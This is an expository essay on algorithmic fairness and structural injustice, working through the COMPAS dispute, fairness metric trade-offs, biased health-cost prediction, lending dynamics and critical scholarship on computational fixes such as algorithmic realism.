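# Structural injustice and scepticism about computational fixes in algorithmic fairness

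## Fairness metrics, structural injustice and the disputed expectation

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer systems that score or rank people affect different social groups, and how to keep those systems from harming some groups more than others. Courts, employers, lenders and welfare offices use such systems to guide decisions about bail, job interviews, loans and fraud checks. Most technical work in the field defines fairness with a fairness metric, a statistical condition on a system's outputs across groups, and then builds or adjusts systems to meet it. Critical scholars, many of them drawing on political philosophy, object that a system can meet this condition while the injustice around it continues. They want algorithms to be judged within the social structure where they operate.

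In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) drew a further expectation from this scholarship, that people who see an algorithm in its unjust setting should become more critical of computational fixes (attempts to remedy an inequality by building or adjusting an algorithm). They tested something close to this on members of the US public, and again in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), and found no such effect across their participants as a whole. How much this result matters to the critics depends on what "should" means in the expectation and on what the critics think is wrong with fairness metrics.

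### How past bias enters a score

A decision-making algorithm takes a description of a person and returns a number or a place in a ranking. Developers usually build one from past records, which pair facts about earlier people (age, prior arrests, the contents of a CV) with some outcome. A statistical procedure searches for the rule that best reproduces the recorded outcomes from those facts, and the system applies that rule to new people. A judge or recruiter then sees the result and decides whether to follow it.

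Much depends on the outcome that an algorithm is trained to predict. In hiring, this is often a past human decision. Lima and colleagues gave some of their participants a scenario of this kind, in which a company's algorithm learns to score applicants from the choices of earlier recruiters. If those recruiters passed over Black applicants in favour of equally qualified white ones, the rule that best fits the records will score Black applicants lower. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the procedure will still have worked by the usual technical tests. Deleting the race column is only a partial fix, because a postcode or the name of a school can carry much of the same information.

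In criminal justice, the problem is different. Developers want to predict offending, but the outcome in their data is usually arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures that put US police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending therefore did reoffend, and if police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the same conduct produces different records. A score could then predict arrests well and still mislead a judge about crime. Chouldechova raises this as a limit on her own analysis, and it also applies to every figure in the dispute that made fairness metrics a public issue.

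### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe, later renamed equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when the jail books them, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the software was biased against Black people.

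The counts behind the charge are in a companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to court records, treated every score above 4 as "higher risk", and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, their counts give these percentages:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
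|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

The first row is the base rate, the share of each group that has the outcome the tool is meant to predict. Each other row relates to a fairness metric. In the exact definitions of these metrics, $S$ is the score, $c$ is the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk, $Y$ is the outcome (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none) and $R$ is the group ($b$ or $w$).

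Demographic parity, which Chouldechova calls statistical parity, holds when the algorithm flags the same share of each group:

$$P(S>c \mid R=b) = P(S>c \mid R=w)$$

COMPAS is far from meeting the condition, at 59% against 35%. The condition does not depend on what people go on to do, and Chouldechova sets it aside because she finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. She finds it better suited to hiring or admissions, where an institution may want equal proportions or the law may require them.

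Calibration holds when a given score goes with the same chance of the outcome in either group. For every score $s$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=b) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=w)$$

Predictive parity is a coarser condition than calibration and compares only the people above the cut-off. The share of them who have the outcome is the positive predictive value (PPV), and predictive parity holds when both groups have the same PPV. A calibrated tool can still fail predictive parity, because one group's high scorers may cluster just above the cut-off while the other's sit near the top. For COMPAS the PPVs are 63% and 59%. Chouldechova counts the tool as approximately calibrated, and as satisfying predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above.

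Finally, equal error rates means that each of two kinds of mistake is equally common in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flags, $P(S>c \mid Y=0)$. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses, $P(S\le c \mid Y=1)$. ProPublica based its case on unequal error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been given a higher-risk score.

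Northpointe rejected the conclusion. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* disputes any racial bias in the COMPAS scales, and its title cites predictive parity as the reason. Anthony Flores and two co-authors defended the tool on grounds of calibration. Some critics also thought the reporters' cut-off was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates between Black and white defendants at 7 too. A gap remained when she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

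So the central dispute was over which row of the table mattered. A judge with a score has reason to care about the third row, because it bears on what the score means, while a defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the fourth.

### Why the metrics conflict

One might hope for a better tool that evens out all the rows. Chouldechova showed that this is impossible whenever the base rates differ, short of a tool that raises no false alarms at all. The proof is one line of arithmetic, an identity that holds within any group:

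$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the group's base rate, and the other terms are as above.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ have the outcome, and the algorithm correctly flags a fraction $1-FNR$ of them. By the definition of PPV, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

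Suppose an algorithm has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

In the first group 500 people reoffend and the algorithm flags 400 of them. A PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four right ones, so the algorithm also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group 200 people reoffend and the algorithm flags 160 of them, along with 40 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 5%. The formula gives the same rates: $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$ and $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05$. Demographic parity fails as well, since the algorithm flags half of the first group and a fifth of the second.

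People in the first group who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the second, even though the algorithm's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. If everyone who is flagged spends a year in jail and no one else is jailed, the people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Chouldechova proves more generally that when flagged people receive one penalty and unflagged people another, the gap between the groups in the average penalty for non-reoffenders equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference between the groups' false positive rates.

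A designer can choose which measures differ between the groups. If the PPV stays at 0.8, lowering the first group's false positive rate to 5% raises its false negative rate to 80%, so the algorithm misses 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that the same change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants in the Broward data to around 70%. Alternatively, the designer can set different cut-offs for different groups to equalise the error rates and let the PPV differ. If both groups had a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, a flag would be right about 94% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, and a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases.

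The identity holds for any way of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's hunches, so it is not a case against algorithms. Chouldechova concludes that nobody should abandon data-driven tools over bad headlines. But the identity means that statistics alone cannot settle a dispute like the one over COMPAS. Fairness is, in her words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and someone has to say which inequality matters more and why.

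### Structural injustice

The base rate $p$ is a given in the identity, and Chouldechova describes it as a constraint over which the designer has no direct control. The gap between base rates of 51% and 39% may come partly from where police patrol and whom they stop, and partly from real differences in conduct, which were themselves shaped over time by housing, schooling and work. The data cannot separate these two sources, and in either case adjusting the score does not change the conditions that produced the gap.

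Structural injustice is disadvantage that arises from the combined working of institutions, norms and past wrongs, often without any one culpable agent. (Lima and colleagues say "systemic injustice" in their experiments.) The idea owes most to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) rejects the view that people owe one another justice only as members of one political community, and argues that these obligations arise from social structural processes. On her account, a structural injustice exists where these processes expose a large category of people to domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their capacities, while widening the opportunities of others. Most of the people involved act within accepted rules, so looking for a guilty party tends to fail. Young held that everyone who contributes to the processes shares a responsibility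 to help change them.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applied Young's idea to algorithms using the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother. She lives in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff are driving up rents. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more, and because other landlords are doing much the same, she can no longer afford to rent anywhere. The landlord may have nothing against single mothers, and selling the building to a kinder person would not change rents across the city. Mandy's situation therefore can't be traced to one person who could be overruled or dismissed, as a prejudiced recruiter could be.

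Structural injustice is harder to distinguish from an unfair distribution, because it nearly always produces one. Theories of distributive justice ask who should get which benefits and burdens. Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness metrics belong to this family, whether or not the computer scientists who wrote them had any philosophy in mind. Some metrics concern the distribution of jobs or loans, and others the distribution of predictive performance. Equal error rates, for example, is in effect a rule for dividing up an algorithm's mistakes. Without dismissing distribution, she objects that a metric measures the pattern of outcomes at one moment and leaves out the power relations that produced it. Two cities might house the same people equally badly today, one because of a flood and the other because of who owns the buildings and who writes the tenancy law. A one-off grant could fix the problem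 in the first city, but in the second the old pattern would probably return.

In Broward County, a single officer's hostility would be prejudice, and the gap between false positive rates of 45% and 23% is a matter of distribution. A structural account concerns the arrangements that would keep the base rates different even if every officer and judge were fair-minded. Such an account is a causal claim that needs evidence from the particular case, because a difference in base rates is not enough to identify its cause.

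### Two readings of "should"

Lima and colleagues state the expectation in the discussion of their hiring experiment. They write that many critics of computational fairness argue that a more socially situated analysis "should make individuals more critical of computational solutions to injustice". They attribute this view to five works, by Abeba Birhane, by Sina Fazelpour and colleagues, by Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen, by Kasirzadeh, and by Lin and Chen. In their second paper, Lima and colleagues repeat the attribution almost word for word and call their results "at odds" with that view.

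The expectation that contextual analysis should make people more sceptical about algorithms is ambiguous, because "should" can express either a reason or a forecast. As a normative claim, it holds that contextual analysis gives people good reason to be more sceptical, that is, to think an algorithm less fair, less trustworthy or less legitimate, or to think that nobody should use it. As a predictive claim, it holds that people will in fact become more sceptical once they receive contextual framing, which presents the algorithm together with information about injustice in the surrounding field.

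A defender of the normative claim has to show that the field is unjust and that the algorithm contributes to the injustice, hides it, or at least draws effort away from a remedy. Some of this is empirical, and the evidence would come from audits, records of what happened after an agency adopted a tool, and comparisons with the decisions people made without it. The comparisons are important because an algorithm that reproduces an old bias could still be less biased than the recruiters it replaces. Someone who distrusts computational fixes as a class, rather than one biased algorithm, also has to explain why a better design would not be enough. Public opinion polls can't settle any of this, because an argument can be sound even if most readers are unmoved by it.

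Unlike the normative claim, the predictive claim needs empirical evidence. The natural test is a vignette experiment, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a short scenario and then ask for their judgements. Only some versions describe the injustice, and because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the framing. If no difference appears, the prediction may still be true. The text may have been too short, the readers may already have known about the injustice, or they may have thought so badly of the algorithm from the start that their ratings had little room to fall. The questions also need to separate criticism of a particular algorithm from scepticism about computational solutions, since a participant can call a hiring algorithm unfair and still believe that a better algorithm would fix the problem.

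Lima and colleagues similarly distinguish normative work on how algorithms ought to operate from descriptive work on what lay people consider fair, and their experiments are descriptive. They have practical reasons to study lay views, since lawmakers may want rules that do not clash with public expectations, and human oversight schemes are likely to rely on ordinary people to notice when an algorithm is unfair. The prediction also matters to critics who hope that public pressure will restrain such systems, because even a good argument will produce little pressure if it does not persuade its audience.

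## How an algorithm can pass a fairness test and leave an injustice in place

A fairness metric compares groups on the outcome an algorithm predicts, among the people it scores, at one moment, and within a boundary its designers have drawn. An algorithm can pass the test even when an injustice lies outside one of these limits. Critics have examples of each case. A better algorithm would solve the problem in some of them, but others require changes to policing, credit rules or bail law.

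### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

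The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the current year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked the patient for enrolment. For other scores above the 55th, the patient's doctor considered whether the programme would help.

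The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, which its developers had trained it to predict. At the median score, Black patients' care cost an average of $5,147 and white patients' $4,995, and the averages were roughly equal at every other score too. The researchers then compared how ill patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

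Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare. They also cite research on Black patients' lower trust in the health system and on how doctors perceive them. Under these conditions, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

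Researchers simulated removing the bias to see how it had affected enrolment. In the simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is the effect of an ideal correction, which no actual algorithm has produced, though *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on different targets, again without race, the change was smaller. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of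 chronic conditions that flared up. The patients ranked highest by the health-trained version accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost-trained version, so switching would make the algorithm less useful to a hospital that cared mainly about spending.

Human review did little to help. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the programme had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

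According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, and this cut one measure of the bias by more than 80%.

The case is therefore evidence against one design choice, the use of cost as a stand-in for need, and the repair was itself computational. It is not evidence against calibration, since testing calibration on illness exposed the problem. A critic can fairly reply that the choice was deliberate, because the programme existed partly to save money and the whole industry predicted costs. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. The new version also did nothing about the barriers that had kept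 spending on Black patients low, although it would direct more care to people facing them.

### Unequal exposure

A courtroom algorithm scores only the people whom the police have brought to court. Imagine two populations of 10,000 people each. The police bring 2,000 people from the first to court and 500 from the second. In each court group, 70% would not reoffend (1,400 and 350 people). The algorithm has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it wrongly flags 280 people from the first and 70 from the second. A member of the first population is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged (2.8% against 0.7%), even though the false positive rates are equal.

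This is a different problem from the conflict between metrics, which arises when base rates differ. Here the base rate among people in court is 30% in both groups, so the algorithm can satisfy every metric at once. If it also misses 30% of reoffenders in each group, it correctly flags 420 people from the first population and 105 from the second. It flags 35% of each court group, and 60% of those flags are correct. The fourfold gap remains because all these rates are calculated only among people in court.

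The false positive rate can even improve as policing gets worse. As *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out, police can lower it by arresting more innocent people whom the algorithm then rates as low risk. Suppose the police arrest another 600 people from the first population who would never reoffend, and the algorithm rates them all as low risk. It still wrongly flags 280 people, but now out of 2,000 who would not reoffend, so the false positive rate falls from 20% to 14%, even though 600 more people have been arrested and nobody is better off.

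A designer could try to compensate with a stricter standard for flagging people from the first population. To bring the wrong flags down to 70, the false positive rate there would have to fall to 5%. The court would then miss more reoffenders from that population and treat defendants with the same risk differently depending on their population. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical essay, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It objects to varying cut-offs by group to equalise errors, because the cut-offs then no longer reflect the interests of the individuals concerned. The essay would reserve the word "bias" for miscalibrated scores and inappropriate cut-offs, but it adds that the fairest course is often to abolish the procedure.

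Whether the fourfold gap is unjust depends partly on whether it comes from policing, conduct or both, the same uncertainty that applies to the base rates in Broward County. A measure of exposure can help to tell these apart. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates crime-forecasting methods in Baltimore, compares each group's or neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. If one of two populations accounted for half of the crime but received 80% of patrols, its ratio would be 1.6 and the other's would be 0.4. In practice the crime figures would have to come from a source other than arrests, or the same policing would distort both shares.

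Equal error rates, like any metric calculated only among defendants, cannot test whether the criminal justice system as a whole is just. Computation can measure the exposure to arrest that these metrics miss. But the person who designs the court's algorithm has no control over whom the police arrest, however they design it.

### Effects over time

A loan can change the borrower. Someone who repays usually ends up with a better credit score, and someone who defaults with a worse one. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's scores when a bank has to satisfy a fairness metric. In their model, a share $\pi(x)$ of the group has score $x$, the bank lends to a fraction $\tau(x)$ of those people, and a loan changes the borrower's score by $\Delta(x)$ on average. The change in the group's mean score is then

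$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

The model covers one round of lending. It assumes that a given score means the same chance of repayment in either group, and that a rejected applicant's score doesn't change. Most of the results also depend on the bank being more cautious than the borrower needs to be, which is realistic because a bank can lose the whole sum in a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan.

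An invented example shows how the model works. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes off 100, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. Of every 100 people in the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance.

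Without intervention, the bank lends to the top 20 of the group's 100 people. They gain an average of 35 points, which raises the group's mean by 7. If the bank also lent to the middle 30, who would gain 5 points each, the mean would rise by 8.5. The bottom 50 would lose an average of 25 points from a loan, and lending to 90 people would lower the group's mean by 1.5.

Now the bank must satisfy demographic parity, which here means lending to the same share of each group. Outside the disadvantaged group, 90 people in every 100 have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 10 have a 50% chance. If the disadvantaged group is a tenth of applicants, the bank earns most by lending to 90% of each group and absorbing the losses on the disadvantaged group, whose mean score falls. If it is 40% of applicants, those losses are too large, and the bank earns most by lending to half of each group. The disadvantaged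 group then gains 8.5 points, more than it would without the rule, but many people in the other group who could have repaid don't get a loan.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity can raise a disadvantaged group's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that the same is true of a rule requiring the bank to lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. This second rule can lead the bank to lend to fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would with no rule. Given the assumption about its caution, an unconstrained bank never lowers the group's mean score, though it may lend less than would be best for the group. Experiments with US credit scores from 2003 matched the theory.

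One of their findings supports fairness metrics. If the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends the group too little, and a rule that increases lending does good in a wider range of cases. Critics who think past injustice has distorted the data therefore have some reason to want such a rule.

The paper instead proposes dropping the comparison between groups and maximising the disadvantaged group's mean score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, a bank that could absorb enough lost profit would lend only to the top and middle bands. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) similarly recommends looking at the consequences of each option. Its example is a fixed budget for free rides to court in a hypothetical population. The allocation that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives about 30%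 of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides produces 710. A policymaker can then decide whether the more equal allocation is worth 20 fewer appearances. Both proposals still use computation, but they reject imposing a metric without estimating its effects, and their success depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, come closer to the structural critics. In their model of mortgage lending, each applicant has a probability $\pi$ of paying on time. (The symbol has a new meaning here.) The lender approves everyone at or above a threshold, and because the law forbids separate rules by race or sex, the threshold is the same for both groups. An on-time payment raises the borrower's $\pi$ by $k$, and a late one lowers it by $ck$, so $c$ is the severity of the penalty relative to the reward.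 Rejected applicants stay where they are. The expected change for an approved applicant is

$$k\pi - ck(1-\pi)$$

which is positive when $\pi$ is above $c/(1+c)$. With $c=2$, the break-even point is two-thirds, as in the lending example above.

In a single round, both groups do best when the lender sets its threshold at the break-even point. Above that point the expected gain grows with $\pi$, so people who start higher gain more. If the advantaged group has at least as large a share of its members above every level of $\pi$ as the disadvantaged group, and nobody reaches 0 or 1, the advantaged group's mean rises by at least as much as the other's, and the gap persists or widens. Another threshold can close the gap only by harming the advantaged group, for instance by approving members who will probably pay late, without benefiting the disadvantaged group. Philosophers call this levelling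 down. If the process runs long enough, each group splits into people who are certain to pay and people stuck below the threshold.

The algorithm does not set the severity of the penalty, $c$. Credit agencies could take fewer points off for a single late payment, and lenders could make it easier to pause payments in a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi call such a change a structural intervention, a term they take from Ben Green. They compared three policies in simulation: moving the threshold, softening the penalty for everyone, and softening it twice as much but only for the disadvantaged group. When they gave most weight to closing the gap, moving the threshold was often enough, because it could narrow the gap by making the advantaged group worse off. When they gave more weight to total gains, softening the penalty only for the disadvantaged group tended to do better. A policymaker may therefore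 have reason to target relief at that group even without caring much about equality for its own sake.

They also applied the model to Massachusetts. They estimated the risk of late payment from Fannie Mae loan records and used it to predict repayment for 2021 mortgage applicants. The predictions for white and Black applicants met the model's condition for a persistent gap. When the penalty was smaller than the reward, both groups moved towards full repayment without any intervention. When the penalty was larger and policymakers could reduce it substantially, relief for everyone worked best.

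This is more an illustration than a forecast. The risk estimate uses only four features of a loan and counts a single late payment, for which mortgage penalties are fairly lenient. The model also reassesses every household in every round, which no real lender does. Zhang and Hosoi cite a contrary result by Williams and Kolter, who updated borrowers' prospects by a slightly different rule and found that fairness constraints can sometimes narrow the gap between groups.

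If the assumptions hold, the model is evidence against relying on threshold adjustments alone, and many fairness metrics amount to rules about thresholds. It suggests that someone who wants to close the gap should spend less effort on the algorithm and more on the rules about late payment, but it gives no reason to remove the algorithm from mortgage approval.

### What designers leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace many failures of this kind to abstraction, the computer science habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. Abstraction is useful for building software, but they argue that fairness and justice are properties of whole social and legal systems, such as a court system or a labour market, and that ascribing them to a tool inside such a system is a mistake. They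 describe five traps that follow from this mistake.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that produces the result. A risk tool might flag 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants. If the judge overrides half of the flags for white defendants and a tenth of those for Black defendants, 10% of white defendants and 18% of Black defendants go to jail, so the tool's equal flag rates don't guarantee equal treatment. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

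The portability trap is reusing a tool where its assumptions no longer hold, as when a court adopts methods built for hiring, or one county's tool moves to another. In the formalism trap, designers treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Under US law, for example, whether a decision is legal often depends on the reason for it, so firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people adapt to a new tool. A judge who sees a risk score for reoffending may come to think of sentencing mainly as a way to keep dangerous people locked up, and give rehabilitation less weight.

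The solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology, bears most directly on computational fixes. Designers who start from an algorithm can keep improving it to account for more of its surroundings without ever asking whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues think that starting from an algorithm is especially unwise when people still disagree about what fairness requires, because code fixes one answer in place, and when the setting is too complex to model, because a rough approximation may make things worse.

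For decisions about jail before trial, Selbst and colleagues would therefore start with the goal of reducing detention. Designers should compare a risk tool with other algorithms, with judges' current practice, and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as a presumption that people charged with non-violent crimes go free. If the tool still looks best, or the law requires one, they should build it and attend to the other four traps. Selbst and colleagues say that fair machine learning is not impossible.

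It is hard to tell in advance when an algorithm should not be used. Kusner and Loftus (2020), who favour computational methods based on causal models, suggest two warning signs in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*. One is that a characteristic such as ethnicity influences nearly all the information the algorithm would use. The other is that earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. In such cases, they write, an algorithm would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

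Some critics go further and argue that a fairness metric protects a bad system. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, reports an argument by Ochigame and co-authors that when researchers label a risk tool fair, they shut out reforms such as ending cash bail or mandatory minimum sentences. Establishing this political effect would require comparing places that did and did not adopt such tools, and the survey cites no such evidence.

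Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, find a related problem in how most metrics define fairness. These metrics require equal treatment for people of equal merit, and "merit" means whatever the decision-maker wants more of, such as productivity in a worker. Suppose an employer could predict perfectly which applicants from two groups would be productive, and hired exactly those. Everyone hired from either group would be productive, so predictive parity would hold. If 60% of applicants in one group and 20% in the other were productive, the employer could hire at those rates and count as fair, whether the difference came from talent or from underfunded schools.

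Kasy and Abebe name three limits of fairness metrics such as predictive parity. Under these metrics, any inequality explained by merit counts as acceptable, only treatment by the algorithm matters, and inequality within groups is left out. In an example of the second limit, two groups each have 100 people, half of them productive. Members of the advantaged group have an income of 1, members of the disadvantaged group have none, and a job adds 1 to anyone's income. When the government subsidises hiring from the disadvantaged group, a firm hires all 100 disadvantaged people and the 50 productive people in the advantaged group. This violates predictive parity, because only half of the disadvantaged hires are productive, while all of the advantaged hires are. When the subsidy ends, the firm hires only the 50 productive people in each group, which satisfies predictive parity. Fifty disadvantaged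 people now have no income, and the variance of incomes across both groups rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

They found a similar pattern in a simulation with the COMPAS data. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives: scores one point lower for Black defendants and one point higher for white defendants, and scores that predicted new arrests perfectly.

| Scores | New arrest among those with a higher-risk score (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Middle half of all jail terms spans |
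|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 24 days |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. The racial gap in jail time is about 12 days with the adjusted scores and about 23 days in both other rows. Perfect prediction leaves that gap almost unchanged but makes jail terms vary much more. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that the estimates of jail time depend on a strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, differences in scores are unrelated to anything else that affects time in jail.

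They propose to judge an algorithm by its effect on inequality across the whole population. In their method, an auditor first chooses a measure of inequality and an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as income or time in jail. The auditor then estimates how the decision changes that outcome for different kinds of people, and calculates how inequality would change if another algorithm made the decisions. Most of their complaint could therefore be remedied by a better calculation.

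Their last question is who gets to choose what an algorithm maximises. Here too they offer a calculation, which infers from a programme's decisions how much weight it gives each person's welfare. If it accepts someone who would gain 1 unit and rejects someone who would gain 2 at the same cost, it is in effect valuing the first person's welfare more than twice as highly. An audit could reveal such a pattern. Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors ask more directly who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. None of this rules out algorithms, but it means that no metric can show that an algorithm's objective is legitimate. Changing who sets the objective requires a change in law, ownership or procedure.

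## What five critical works conclude about computational fixes

The five works that Lima and colleagues cite for their expectation differ on what to conclude if fairness metrics leave out too much. One could conclude that the field needs better metrics, that designers should study more of an algorithm's surroundings, that responsibility extends well beyond the designers, or that nobody should build certain algorithms at all. All five works date from 2020 to 2022, and their authors write mainly for people who build or study algorithms.

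### The ambulance problem

Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, criticise a way of thinking in computer science that they call algorithmic formalism. Formalists treat algorithms and their designers as neutral. They judge an algorithm by what its mathematics can express, such as speed and accuracy, and assume that algorithms can help with almost any problem.

Green and Viljoen use traffic planning as one example. Since the 1920s, planners have used models in which more road capacity means less congestion. But drivers respond to easier travel by driving more, and the roads fill up again. The models treat people's behaviour as fixed, even though new roads change it. Green and Viljoen see the same habit in the COMPAS debate, and quote Chouldechova's description of base rates as a constraint. They accept that treating base rates as fixed is reasonable for someone scoring defendants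 today. They object that the field does this routinely, so designers weigh one kind of error against another and never consider whether to abolish pretrial detention.

They argue that adding a fairness metric does not cure formalism, because it turns a criticism into one more quantity to optimise. They mention a paper about an algorithm that community opposition had blocked. The researchers responded that they could model the families' concerns as further objectives.

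Green and Viljoen take their alternative from legal history. Around 1900, American judges tended to deduce their rulings from general principles. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Critics known as legal realists replied that judges should consider actual working conditions and how a ruling would affect them. Realism added to formal reasoning in law without ever fully replacing it. An algorithmic realist would likewise keep the mathematics, but would also be open about political aims, learn from other disciplines and ask whether a problem suits an algorithm. Green and Viljoen call this last attitude agnostic, meaning that the realist commits to a social goal but not to a particular way of reaching it.

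Their main example comes from one author's work as a data scientist for a city's ambulance service, which wanted faster response times. The obvious project was an algorithm to optimise dispatch. But the author found that the service was spending much of its resources on emergency calls for people struggling with homelessness, mental illness or addiction, who needed social services more than acute medical care. The author and the service instead created a unit of medical technicians who travelled by bicycle or car and were specially trained to connect people with those services. An analysis of past incidents determined when and where the unit would operate.

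So data analysis shaped the policy, but no algorithm made or guided decisions about individuals. The example shows how studying the context can change a project. It is weaker evidence that the new project was better, because Green and Viljoen give no response times from before and after the change. The city could also have combined the new policy with optimised dispatch for the remaining calls.

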